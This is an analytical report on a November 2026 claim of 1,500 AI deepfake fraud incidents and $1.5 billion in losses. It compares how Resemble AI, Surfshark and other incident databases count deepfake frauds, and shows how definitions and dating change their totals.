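# The November 2026 Count of 1,500 AI Audio and Video Frauds

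## What the November 2026 report says, and what its words mean

According to a report published in November 2026, audio and video made with artificial intelligence (AI) drove more than 1,500 fraud incidents in 2026 and caused $1.5 billion in direct losses. Both figures are unconfirmed, and it is unclear who published the report or how the figures were produced. In this new kind of fraud, a criminal uses AI to imitate the face or voice of someone the victim trusts, and the victim hands over money.

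Several organisations count such frauds, and their totals differ widely. Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection, counted 1,567 deepfake incidents for 2025 in *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026). Surfshark, which sells privacy software, counted 809 for nine months of 2026, and the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 that mention AI. The totals differ partly because "incident", "drove", "direct losses" and even "in 2026" each have more than one reasonable meaning, and the choice can change a total several times over.

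### Deepfakes and cloned voices

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) explains that the word appeared in 2017 and combines "deep learning", the technique behind most current AI, with "fake". Early examples mostly showed celebrities or politicians saying absurd things and were easy to spot. Deepfakes are now harder to spot. When a friend posted a deepfake of himself next to a real recording, Palmer, a technology journalist who has covered the subject for years, could not tell which was which.

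Voice cloning means using a recording of a person to make synthetic speech that sounds like them. Jessica Barker of the security firm Cygenta, quoted in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026), says a recording of twelve seconds or less can be enough.

Many deepfakes have nothing to do with theft. According to a summary titled *Deepfake Threat Report*, 46 percent of the audio fakes in Resemble AI's 2025 data were aimed at financial fraud, but 51 percent of the video fakes were attacks on someone's reputation. Resemble AI's count of 1,567 deepfake incidents therefore doesn't confirm the November report's count of 1,500 frauds, even though the two numbers are close.

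Fakes made to get money can reach victims in several ways. One is a social media advertisement in which a well-known person appears to recommend an investment, and people who believe it pay in. A single clip can reach a huge audience. Surfshark found that social media was the first point of contact in 438 of 768 deepfake frauds, or 57 percent.

A fraudulent phone call targets one person at a time, and the caller may sound like a relative in an emergency or the victim's employer. Barker considers cloned voices more common than fake video and says that attackers typically reserve video for specific, high-value targets. On a video call, the victim sees what looks like a superior or a colleague and has little time to check. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) also lists call centres and internal help desks as targets, because staff there have to decide quickly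 whether a caller is genuine.

Identity checks are different because no money changes hands when a fraudster passes one. A bank that opens accounts online may ask for pictures of a document and of the applicant's face, and a fraudster can submit synthetic ones. Any loss comes later, when someone uses the account to borrow or to move stolen funds. Statistics on this kind of fraud often count attempts, as in the projection by the identity-checking company Shufti that Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* reports. An attempt that the bank stops may cost it next to nothing, so a fivefold or sixfold rise in attempts doesn't imply any particular rise in losses.

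### A case to try the words on

One prosecution illustrates nearly every difficulty with the November claim. On 5 November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men over the theft of about $129 million from companies around the world (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026).

Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) describes the method alleged in the indictment. An employee received fake audio or video in which the company's chief executive appeared to ask for help with a confidential transaction and tell the employee to contact lawyers at a major international firm. The lawyers were impostors. They, or others in the scheme, had the employee wire the money to an account that the group controlled, and the group then turned it into cryptocurrency. These are allegations, and in November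 the extradition requests for all three men were still pending.

Criminals used this kind of deception long before deepfakes. In the older form, called business email compromise, they email a false instruction that appears to come from the boss.

### "Incident"

What counts as one incident depends on the tally. Suppose a fake advertisement persuades 10,000 people to pay $500 each. Police who pursue the advertisers would count one case worth $5 million, while a consumer agency that counts the people harmed would count 10,000 cases worth $500 each. Both methods are sensible, but under the second, this one advertisement would produce more than six times the November report's total of 1,500 incidents.

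The $129 million case can also be divided this way. Prosecutors describe one scheme, but its victims include a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million, a pet food company in Florida ($5.2 million), a hospital system in Missouri ($4.8 million) and a bank in Rhode Island ($2.7 million). Palmer says the British company lost the most. If no victim lost more than $11.6 million, there must be at least twelve victims to reach $129 million. The case could therefore count as one incident of $129 million, or as twelve or more that average less than $11 million.

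In databases that editors or software build from news coverage, the unit can be much broader, and a single entry can cover something that hardly anyone would call an event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such database on harm from AI. One entry, OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), covers fake-voice calls to a quarter of the US population in one year, which would be tens of millions of people. Another, OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), covers $893 million of losses in the United States, £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain and a wave of fraud against online gambling in Africa.

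Working from the news also means deciding which stories are about the same fraud. SecurityBrief US reports that Resemble AI drew its 1,567 incidents from 3,253 news stories, or roughly two stories per incident. A hurried compiler could log the November indictment as two frauds, because *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the sum at $129 million, while the headline in Information Age gives $190 million, the same amount in Australian dollars. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" could also miss the primary source, because an order by President Trump has led the US Department of Justice to write "super intelligence" instead.

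Even counts from the same company can disagree. Resemble AI's *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) lists 2,031 verified incidents for a single quarter, more than the company later published for the entire year.

The 1,500 incidents in the November report are probably not individual victims, though it is unclear what they are. The FBI's 22,000 complaints come from one year and one country's crime reporting system. If only a tenth of them involved a fake voice or face, that would already be 2,200. Unless the report covers a small area, it must count either something larger than a single victim or only the frauds that somebody noticed.

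### "Drove"

To say that AI "drove" a fraud is to judge that someone used AI-made media in it and that the media account for some of the loss. The word can mean only that a fake was present or, more strongly, that the fraud would have failed without it. Most tallies can at best show that a fake was present, but readers who see "drove" will tend to assume the stronger meaning.

In the $129 million case, the fake chief executive opened the conversation. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to impersonate lawyers as well as executives, but Palmer notes that the details leave open whether the lawyers were deepfakes or just people on the telephone. One defendant allegedly played the lawyers himself and kept a script titled "lawyer call", which he could have done without AI. Palmer thinks these frauds succeed in large part because an order from the boss puts pressure on a junior employee.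 That pressure doesn't require AI either, so some of the same employees might well have paid after a convincing email.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two readings can be. Let *p*₀ be the share of attempts that succeed without AI and *p*₁ the share that succeed with it. Of the successful frauds in which AI was present, the fraction that AI made possible is then

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

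Page cites a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that scams combining fake text messages with voice calls succeeded 40 percent more often than email phishing. Verizon's comparison concerns the channel, not cloned voices, so it only illustrates a plausible size of effect. If ten in every hundred attempts succeed by email and fourteen succeed with a cloned voice, AI is present in fourteen successful frauds, and four of those, or 29 percent, would not have succeeded without it.

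This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but it may rise, because cheap fakes let a fraudster target more people. If AI also doubles the attempts from 100 to 200, there are 28 victims instead of 10, and AI accounts for 18 of the 28, or 64 percent. Nobody can work out either number from a list of frauds in which AI appeared, because the list doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

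It is also often unclear whether a fraud used AI. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a "suspected" deepfake incident in the past year. The word "suspected" matters because few people record their phone calls. Someone who has lost a lot of money to a familiar voice may conclude that it was a clone when it was a competent mimic on a bad line, and a company may find a clone less embarrassing to admit to. Equally, a victim of a clone who never suspects AI will report an ordinary fraud, and no deepfake tally will include it.

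### "Direct losses"

A direct loss is the money a victim hands over to the fraudster. It leaves out the cost of investigation, repair, staff time and damaged reputation. A company that wires $10 million to an impostor and then spends $1 million on lawyers and investigators has a direct loss of $10 million.

But suppose its bank freezes $6 million before the money moves on. The gross loss is still $10 million, the net loss is $4 million, and "direct" could describe either. How much this matters depends on how often victims recover money. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 22 percent of organisations recovered at least three quarters of what they had lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41 percent in 2023. The survey covers all payment fraud, with or without AI. For about a fifth of those organisations, the net loss was at most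 a quarter of the gross loss. These figures suggest that recovery is getting rarer, but a total that ignores it could still be well above what victims finally lost.

A documented loss is a direct loss for which a published source gives an amount. Many frauds never get a published amount, since a company has little reason to publicize that it was fooled. In Resemble AI's annual report, more than 80 percent of incidents have no damage figure, and the $1.28 billion total comes from the rest. Some of the incidents without a figure, such as fake intimate images, may have involved no payment, so the gap is probably smaller among frauds alone. If the November report uses the same kind of evidence, its $1.5 billion omits every fraud whose victim kept the amount private, and the true total could be much higher.

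Published amounts are sometimes wrong. Jagtiani and colleagues write that an employee in Hong Kong wired 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2 million, to fraudsters in 2024, but the CNN article in their footnote has $25 million in its headline. Anyone who took the loss from their text would record nearly $22 million less than the headline figure, a difference equal to about 1.5 percent of the November report's total. The $129 million figure is a prosecutor's allegation that a court has yet to examine.

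### "In 2026"

A fraud has at least three dates: when the deception took place, when the victim paid and when the public heard of it. The first two are usually close together if the victim makes a single bank transfer, but they can be many months apart in an investment fraud, where the victim may see an advertisement one year and still be paying the next.

The date of the news can be later still. The thefts in the $129 million case allegedly took place between 2024 and 2026. The arrests followed in June, August and September 2026, and the US Department of Justice made the charges public in November. A tally by news date puts the whole amount in 2026, while a tally by fraud date has to spread it over three years, and the public accounts of the case do not include a yearly breakdown. If data collection for the November report ended in September, the case may be missing from it.

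Researchers also mistake the date of a report for the date of the fraud. Jagtiani and colleagues date a $35 million theft by cloned voice to October 2021, but their source is a Forbes article from 14 October 2021 about what police had found. October seems to be the month of the article, and the theft presumably happened earlier.

A report published in November cannot cover the full year. If its 1,500 incidents came from ten months, the same pace would give 1,800 by the end of December, which could be compared with the total for a full year such as 2025. A company may take weeks to notice a fraud and longer to disclose it, so a count by date of fraud will be too low for the most recent months, and a count by date of news will include old frauds only recently disclosed.

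### One million dollars each

Dividing $1.5 billion by 1,500 incidents gives a mean of $1 million, which readers could easily mistake for the cost of a typical deepfake fraud.

Suppose ten invented frauds cost $10 million in total. Nine victims lose $100,000 each, and the tenth loses $9.1 million. The mean loss is $1 million, although no victim lost anything close to that. The median, which is the middle amount when the losses are ordered by size, is $100,000. Without the one large fraud, the mean would also be $100,000. Ten frauds of $1 million each would have the same total and mean but would call for quite different precautions.

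Real losses look more like the lopsided set. In the Surfshark data, social media frauds account for $2.16 billion, or 55 percent of the money, so all 768 frauds total about $3.9 billion and average about $5.1 million. But 185 of them, nearly a quarter, account for only $14.6 million, an average of about $79,000. These are frauds such as impersonating a family member or inventing a lost pet. In the survey that Palmer describes, a quarter of the companies that fell victim to deepfake attacks lost more than $1 million. Most therefore lost less than that, and companies presumably have more to lose than individuals.

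Missing amounts distort the mean in the other direction. If four fifths of the 1,500 incidents had no published loss, as in Resemble AI's data, the $1.5 billion would come from the remaining 300, an average of $5 million each. Dividing by 1,500 would then count the 1,200 unknown losses as zero.

One large incident can change the mean. If the November report counts the $129 million scheme as a single incident, it would account for 8.6 percent of all the money, and removing it would lower the mean for the other 1,499 incidents to about $915,000.

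## Resemble AI's database: 1,567 deepfake incidents in 2025

Resemble AI counted 1,567 deepfake incidents for 2025, but only about a fifth of them are frauds. Most of those frauds have no known loss, so the $1.28 billion in losses that the company reports comes from roughly 60 cases.

### From news stories to incidents

According to Resemble AI's press release *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone's Problem* (2026), staff maintain the database from media coverage around the world and remove duplicates. The public can propose entries for the online version, the *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database*, by sending a link to a published article. The company does not accept private recordings, and it checks each proposal before adding it.

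In its annual report, the company calls the 3,253 news stories "reported incidents" and the 1,567 that remain after it merges duplicates "unique" incidents. Ten newspaper articles about one theft count as ten reported incidents but one unique incident.

About 1,270 of the 1,567 incidents (81 percent) had only one news source, about 245 had two to four, and 54 had five or more. If each source ran one story, those 54 incidents must have averaged roughly 19 to 28 stories each for the total to reach 3,253. Merging stories about the same incident therefore matters most for a small number of famous cases. These may include the largest thefts, and if the company fails to merge two accounts of a large theft, it counts the loss twice.

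Resemble AI also describes its incidents as "verified" and "peer-reviewed". It does not name the reviewers on the report's web page, and it emails the full methodology only to people who register. Judging by the submission rules, "verified" means that a publication reported the event and someone at the company checked the entry. It probably doesn't mean that an expert examined the recording and found it to be synthetic. About 1,270 of the incidents have only one source, so there is no second account to compare. If a reporter took a victim's word that a voice was cloned, the database includes the victim's guess as a verified incident.

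The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells deepfake detection. It announced the annual report together with a new detection extension for the Chrome browser, and it ended its report on the third quarter of 2025 by arguing that the quarter's events vindicated its move into detection for large companies. This doesn't make the counts false. The annual total is much lower than some of the company's earlier totals, which would be surprising if it always chose the most alarming number.

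### Where the money comes from

For 2025, Resemble AI lists 41 corporate frauds with $74.9 million in documented losses and 289 consumer frauds with $1.34 billion. These 330 frauds make up 21 percent of the 1,567 incidents. Another 311 incidents involve sexual images of children or intimate images of people who did not consent to them. The remaining 926 are mostly political fakes and attacks on brands and reputations.

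Fraud overlaps with the company's other categories. Its category for brands and reputations includes fake endorsements, and a fake endorsement of an investment is also a fraud once somebody pays. *Deepfake Threat Report* distinguishes the "target", whose likeness the fake uses, from the "victim", who suffers the harm. If a deepfake of a singer persuades a pensioner to invest, the singer is the target and the pensioner is the victim. But a news story may cover only the singer's complaint, and the company could then reasonably file the incident under reputation. The true number of frauds among the 1,567 incidents could therefore be somewhat higher than 330.

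Resemble AI has no loss figure for 71 percent of the corporate frauds and 83 percent of the consumer frauds. That leaves about 12 corporate and 49 consumer cases with a figure, or 61 in all. The company's statement that more than 80 percent of incidents disclosed no damage seems to describe only the frauds, since 82 percent of the 330 have no loss figure. Across all 1,567 incidents, the share would be about 96 percent, unless other kinds of deepfake also caused documented losses.

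One consumer fraud accounts for $700 million, about half of the combined losses. The other 48 consumer frauds with a known loss average about $13 million. Few consumers have that much to lose, so many of these entries must be schemes with many victims. The largest corporate loss is $35 million, and the other 11 average $3.6 million. A 10 percent error in the $700 million figure would change the combined total by $70 million, nearly as much as all the documented corporate losses together.

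The corporate and consumer losses add up to about $1.41 billion, which is $135 million more than the $1.28 billion in the company's headline. Resemble AI labels the two smaller figures "total verified financial damage" but doesn't explain the difference on the report's page. Some frauds may count as both corporate and consumer, but that overlap can't explain the whole difference. Even if the consumer total included every dollar of corporate loss, the combined figure would be $1.34 billion, still $60 million above the headline. The company may have calculated the figures on different dates or left some losses out of the headline because it was less sure of them.

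Some of the losses also seem to belong to earlier years. In its press release, Resemble AI says that corporate deepfake incidents stayed in the news for an average of 3.5 years, which is impossible for events that first came to light in 2025. The $35 million loss is a likely example. Resemble AI's third-quarter report lists it under August and says that someone cloned a voice to impersonate a company director and obtain the transfer. If this is the cloned-voice theft that Forbes described in October 2021, nearly half of the documented corporate losses for 2025 date from 2021 or earlier.

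### How the count for 2025 changed

Resemble AI has published several inconsistent counts for 2025. Its first quarterly report lists 163 incidents and more than $200 million in losses, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Deepfake Scams Surge*. Its *Q2 2025 AI Deepfake Security Report* (2025) lists 487 incidents and $347 million in losses, and its third-quarter report lists 2,031 incidents.

Two more totals follow from other numbers. In a December press release about new investment, Resemble AI (2025) gave 363 business incidents as 4.6 percent of a total and 488 financial incidents as 6.1 percent, so the total must have been about 8,000. A year later, Resemble AI's online database showed about 1,600 incidents for the latest 365 days, up 57 percent on the 365 days before, so the earlier period, which nearly coincides with 2025, must have had about 1,000.

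| Published | Period | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter report | January to April 2025 | 163 |
| July 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | 487 |
| October 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | 2,031 |
| December 2025 | Apparently 2025 to date | about 8,000 (implied) |
| March 2026 | All of 2025 | 1,567 |
| December 2026 | December 2024 to December 2025 | about 1,000 (implied) |

Resemble AI's third-quarter report counted 2,031 incidents, more than the 1,567 in its annual report, so the company must have changed its method after October 2025. The third-quarter report called its cases "unique", but the company had probably merged duplicate reports much less thoroughly. The count of cases with a known loss is also lower in the annual report, at about 61 for the whole year compared with 385 for the third quarter alone.

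Merging duplicates might explain the drop from 2,031, which could be a count of news stories. It can't by itself explain the drop from 8,000, because the annual report started from only 3,253 stories. Either the company also removed thousands of entries it no longer considered relevant, or the December percentages refer to a larger collection that includes years before 2025.

A stricter reviewer might remove some of the "major incidents" in the third-quarter report. One is an AI image of a flooded television studio that served as a warning about scams. In another, a police department used ChatGPT to add its logo to a photograph of seized drugs, and the software altered other details of the picture. Neither was a fraud or made a person seem to say or do something they had not.

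Entries vary just as much in size. The report counts fake nude images of schoolgirls in New Jersey, Texas, Washington, Florida, Pennsylvania, Southern California and Iowa as one incident. Another entry covers a man in Ohio who believed a fake video of the singer Jelly Roll and sent $70 in gift cards, and a plain count gives that fraud the same weight as the $700 million one. The August entry with the $35 million transfer also includes a separate event, the hacking of the airline Qantas.

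The company has continued to revise its data since the annual report. If the online database now has about 1,000 incidents for 2025, the company has removed or redated roughly a third of the 1,567. The split between consumer and corporate fraud has also changed. The database contains 473 consumer and 215 corporate frauds, of which about 288 and 100 are from 2026. That leaves at most 185 consumer and 115 corporate frauds for 2025, compared with 289 and 41 in the annual report. The total changed little, from 330 to 300, so the company seems to have reclassified many consumer frauds as corporate ones.

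Surfshark's *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) also gives a lower total for 2025, 970 incidents, even though it combines this database with two others. The 1,567 figure is therefore best understood as the result of one set of rules, applied in March 2026, that Resemble AI no longer appears to use.

### Counts for 2026

In August 2026 several outlets reported a count of 821 deepfake attacks. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* attributes it to Resemble AI, which based its count for the first half of the year on 1,760 news reports. Because the count is a later instalment of the same series, it can't independently support the company's other figures.

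The coverage also blurs the difference between attacks and files. The headline in Tom's Guide linked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to most of the attacks, but the article attributes to Grok 87 percent of the AI-generated files connected to them. Riverfront Times gives the figure as 87 percent of the files that researchers could trace to a particular tool, and puts the number of files at about 3.46 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days around the turn of the year. Three million is about 87 percent of 3.46 million, so Grok's entire share may come from a single episode, which could count as one or a handful of the 821 attacks.

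By early November, Resemble AI's online database had about 1,470 incidents for 2026, including about 390 frauds. It now has about 970 incidents for the first half of the year, about 150 more than the 821 the company originally published, while the count for 2025 has not grown.

The monthly numbers are hard to interpret as a record of crime. The database has about 100 incidents for April, 330 for May and 235 for June, then about 100 again by August. Consumer frauds rise from 13 in April to 50 in May and then stay between 30 and 44 a month until October. Criminals may have become more active in May, but the company may also have started to scan more news outlets or adopted new software for sorting the stories, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which caused the jump.

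Here too, the losses come from few cases. The company records $2.4 billion in "direct losses" from 201 of about 2,600 incidents. Nearly all the incidents date from the past two years, so the $2.4 billion covers both 2025 and 2026. *Deepfake Threat Report* cites a much higher forecast of $5.8 billion for 2026 alone, which the company calculated by multiplying its 2025 loss figure by 4.5. With less than two months of the year left, the documented losses for both years were less than half that forecast.

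### Whether the November figures restate those for 2025

Both of the November report's figures resemble numbers already published about 2025. The count of 1,567 incidents rounds down to "more than 1,500", and *Deepfake Threat Report* had already used the phrase "over 1,500 verified incidents". As for the money, Resemble AI's chief executive, Ahmed (2025), wrote in *Resemble AI Secures $13M to Combat Rising AI Generated Threats* that deepfake fraud caused $1.56 billion in losses "in 2025 alone".

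That statement about 2025 is wrong. In the press release on the same investment, Resemble AI attributes the $1.56 billion to Surfshark's *AI drives deepfake losses to $1.56 billion* (2025), which adds up losses since 2019. Losses were $130 million for 2019 to 2023, nearly $400 million for 2024 and just over $1 billion for 2025 up to September. Resemble AI therefore presented almost seven years of losses as the total for one year. Surfshark also took part of its data from Resemble AI, so the company was citing an outside source for a figure based partly on its own database.

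Someone who turned these numbers into the November claim would have had to move them from 2025 to 2026, treat all 1,567 deepfakes as frauds, and combine the count with a loss total from a different study and period. That would take several mistakes, but similar ones have happened. Resemble AI gave the wrong period for the $1.56 billion, and the Tom's Guide headline confused files with attacks.

The count of 1,500 would involve fewer mistakes if it came from Resemble AI's data for 2026 rather than 2025. The online database had about 1,470 incidents for the year by early November and about 1,600 for the latest 365 days. It also uses the term "direct losses", as the November report does. A count taken from there would cover roughly the right year, and the only mistake would be treating deepfakes of all kinds as frauds.

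The dollar losses fit this explanation less well. If 2025 still accounts for $1.28 billion of the database's $2.4 billion, at most $1.1 billion is left for 2026, well short of $1.5 billion. But the company has revised its 2025 incidents so heavily that it may have revised their losses too, which would make this subtraction unreliable.

The November report may restate Resemble AI's 2025 figures, give a new count from the same database or rely on an unrelated source, and the available evidence does not show which. Resemble AI's current method yields counts far below 1,500 deepfake frauds a year: 330 in the annual report for 2025 and about 390 for 2026 by early November. The looser method in its report on the third quarter of 2025 would yield well over 1,500, because the 774 financial frauds counted in those three months correspond to about 3,100 a year.

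## Surfshark's combined count: 809 incidents in nine months of 2026

On 10 November 2026 Surfshark published a study that merges Resemble AI's database with two others, but its count is still well below the November report's. Surfshark found 809 deepfake incidents of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, perhaps 256 of them frauds. It put losses for the period at $972 million. These figures may change a lot, because Surfshark's figure for 2025 losses has more than doubled since October 2025.

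Surfshark's products include a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a customer's internet traffic, and a service that has personal information removed from data brokers' files. Its research draws attention to online threats and therefore to its products, although a VPN does little to protect people from phone calls that use cloned voices.

The study covers January 2020 to September 2026 and counts events involving synthetic video, images or audio that the press reported. Of the 2,430 incidents, 768 (32 percent) were frauds, and many of the others were political. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) describes another Surfshark study, which found 235 election deepfakes in 46 countries.

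| Period | Deepfake incidents of all kinds | Losses from deepfake fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 252 | $83 million |
| 2024 | 399 | $335 million |
| 2025 | 970 | $2.52 billion |
| January to September 2026 | 809 | $972 million |

The 809 incidents are 24 percent more than the 651 in the same nine months of 2025, but losses fell 23 percent, from about $1.26 billion to $972 million. Surfshark reports a 55 percent rise in losses because it compares the twelve months to September 2026 with the previous twelve. The later period includes the last quarter of 2025, when losses were $1.26 billion, more than in the next three quarters combined.

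### Where the incidents come from

Besides Resemble AI's collection of news stories, Surfshark used the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both cover every kind of harm from AI, but they work very differently.

Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), they create one entry for each event and attach later articles to it. They record public allegations without judging their truth. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. This test is close to the stronger meaning of "drove", though editors usually have only news coverage to judge by.

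Two of these rules can add incidents without adding any stolen money. The database includes near harm, so if a bank employee stops a customer who is about to pay a voice-cloning fraudster, the event still counts. A campaign can also have its own entry alongside entries for individual cases within it, so adding up the entries may count the same theft twice.

The database is also fairly small. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, a rate of about 440 in nine months. Even if all of them were deepfakes, they would account for only about half of Surfshark's 809. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes impersonation for profit, especially fake investment offers, as the largest group among 108 new entries. One of the 108 dated from 2020, so events can enter the data years late.

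The OECD relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and about 1,000 events a day mention AI. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to harm, or unrelated. They also classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

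The OECD does not check the news stories independently. It also warns that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to be counted as a separate event. A fraud can make news at the arrest, the indictment and the sentencing, often months apart, so it becomes three entries unless the software matches the articles.

*AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), one of the OECD's broadest entries, gives worldwide losses of $14 billion, a figure from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. Surfshark can't have included that sum, because its total for 2025 is $2.52 billion. It also can't have included all of the $893 million in US losses from another OECD entry, since its US total for the whole period is $705 million. Surfshark therefore seems to have left out at least some of the broad estimates and concentrated on particular cases.

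Surfshark must also have discarded much of Resemble AI's data. By December, Resemble AI's online database had about 970 incidents for the first half of 2026 alone, more than Surfshark counted over nine months from three sources. Resemble AI now also covers harm from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), and Surfshark would have had no reason to keep those entries. Surfshark may also have copied the data before Resemble AI added some of the entries. Either way, Surfshark's count is stricter than Resemble AI's but still relies on its data.

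### Which frauds cost the most

Investment scams lead by number and by money.

| Type of fraud | Incidents | Losses | Mean per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 254 (33%) | $1.75 billion (45%) | $6.9 million |
| Finance and banking | 103 (13%) | $1.14 billion (29%) | $11.1 million |
| Corporate fraud | 56 (7%) | $545 million (14%) | $9.7 million |
| Product promotion | 140 (18%) | $277 million (7%) | $2.0 million |
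| Romance scams | 30 (4%) | $179 million (5%) | $6.0 million |
| Other | 185 (24%) | $14.6 million (under 1%) | $0.08 million |

These averages count unpublished losses as zero, and a single incident can have thousands of victims. Surfshark's mid-2025 edition, *Deepfake fraud caused financial losses nearing $900 million*, describes an investment fraud run from Tbilisi, Georgia, that took $35 million from more than 6,000 people, an average of less than $6,000 each.

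Surfshark also sorted the frauds by the way the victim first came into contact with them.

| First contact | Incidents | Losses | Mean per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 438 (57%) | $2.16 billion (55%) | $4.9 million |
| Phone calls | 93 (12%) | $181 million (5%) | $1.9 million |
| Websites | 65 (8%) | $765 million (20%) | $11.8 million |
| Messaging apps | 46 (6%) | $84 million (2%) | $1.8 million |
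| Video calls | 25 (3%) | $363 million (9%) | $14.5 million |
| Passing identity checks | 25 (3%) | $276 million (7%) | $11.0 million |
| Not listed | 76 (10%) | about $80 million (2%) | about $1 million |

Video calls account for 3 percent of cases but 9 percent of losses. This fits Barker's view that attackers save video for valuable targets. Surfshark likewise attributes the high losses mainly to fake meetings with companies and to romance scams. But there were only 25 cases, so a few very large thefts could also explain the result.

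The figure for video calls has also changed too much to be reliable. *Social media the top culprit as deepfake fraud grows* (Davison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Surfshark put losses through "video platforms" at $62 million. By November, losses through video calls were $363 million. That $301 million increase is larger than all the losses Surfshark recorded for the third quarter of 2026, so it can't have come from new cases alone. The July edition also had a separate "impersonation fraud" category of $911 million, which Surfshark no longer uses, and some of those losses have probably been reclassified under video calls.

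By contrast, the losses attributed to messaging apps fell. Surfshark's *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026) attributed $199 million of losses to WhatsApp and $167 million to Telegram for 2025. The November study attributes $84 million to all messaging apps over nearly seven years. Surfshark used to divide a loss equally among platforms when a report named several. It now assigns each fraud to one main channel, so a scam that starts with a Facebook advertisement and continues on WhatsApp counts under social media.

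Surfshark's fraud categories have also changed. In the spring of 2026, Surfshark attributed $124 million of US losses to fraudsters who imitated family members, according to KnowBe4's *Deepfake Fraud Causes Billions in Losses* (2026). In November it counted these frauds under "other", which totaled only $14.6 million worldwide. The US total barely changed, from $712 million to $705 million, so Surfshark probably moved most of the $124 million to another category, and the lower figure doesn't show that losses from these frauds fell.

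Surfshark also appears to have counted some money that lenders might have lost as money they did lose. The mid-2025 edition includes more than 1,100 attempts in Indonesia to obtain loans by fooling identity checks, with "potential losses" of about $138.5 million. Digital Journal's *The global reach of deepfakes revealed*, which describes the spring 2026 edition, gives Indonesia's total as $139 million, nearly all of it from such loans. Surfshark's figure for Indonesia has since risen to $615 million, and it is unclear how much of that anyone paid out.

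A few entries are also deepfakes only in a loose sense, because they need not imitate a person. The mid-2025 edition counted $10 million in royalties that someone collected on AI-made music, and the November study includes fake photographs of lost pets. The sums are small, but the entries add to the number of incidents.

### Comparison with the November report

The November report's 1,500 frauds in one year are about twice the 768 that Surfshark found in nearly seven years. Surfshark doesn't give a separate fraud count for 2026. If frauds made up 32 percent of incidents in 2026, as they did over the whole period, there were about 256 in nine months, or 341 a year at the same pace. The November figure is more than four times that annual rate.

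The estimate of 256 is rough because the mix of deepfakes changes. Gibson reports that the United States had 34 election deepfakes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2024. More political fakes would lower fraud's share. But even if all 809 incidents had been frauds, the yearly pace would be only about 1,080.

The losses are much closer. At an even pace, $972 million in nine months would come to about $1.3 billion in a year, compared with $1.5 billion in the November report. To reach $1.5 billion by the end of December, Surfshark would have to count another $528 million in the last quarter, more than in any of the first three.

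The incident counts may differ much more than the loss totals because the sources use different units of counting. Splitting one fraud into several entries raises the count without adding losses. Counting every victim would give far more than 1,500 incidents, since the Tbilisi fraud alone had more than 6,000 victims. The November report might use a unit between a whole fraud and a single victim, such as each company or each fake advertisement in a campaign.

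Counting attempts could have a similar effect. Surfshark appears to treat the 1,100 loan applications in Indonesia as one incident, but counting each application separately would bring the total most of the way to 1,500. Removing fewer duplicates would also raise the number. Resemble AI found about two news stories for each incident in 2025, and at that ratio 341 frauds a year would become roughly 700. That is still well short of 1,500, unless the compiler also included deepfakes unrelated to money.

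Alternatively, the November report may draw on private records. Banks, insurers and security companies know of frauds that never reach the news. Most of these are probably small, since large thefts attract more attention, so adding them would raise the number of incidents faster than the losses. This explanation fits the average loss per fraud, which is $1 million in the November report and $3.8 million in Surfshark's figures ($972 million divided by an estimated 256 frauds).

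If the records were private, the November report and Surfshark's count would also cover different frauds, so the similar losses would be partly a coincidence.

### How the losses for 2025 grew

Surfshark has published at least six editions of its study since mid-2025, and each new figure it has given for 2025 losses has been higher than the last.

| Edition | Losses in 2025 | Losses in 2024 | Total for all years |
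|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $410 million (to June) | $359 million | $897 million |
| October 2025 | just over $1 billion (to September) | nearly $400 million | $1.56 billion |
| January 2026 | $1.1 billion (to September) | $360 million | not given |
| Spring 2026 | $1.65 billion | not given | $2.19 billion |
| July 2026 | not given | not given | $3.7 billion |
| November 2026 | $2.52 billion | $335 million | $3.91 billion |

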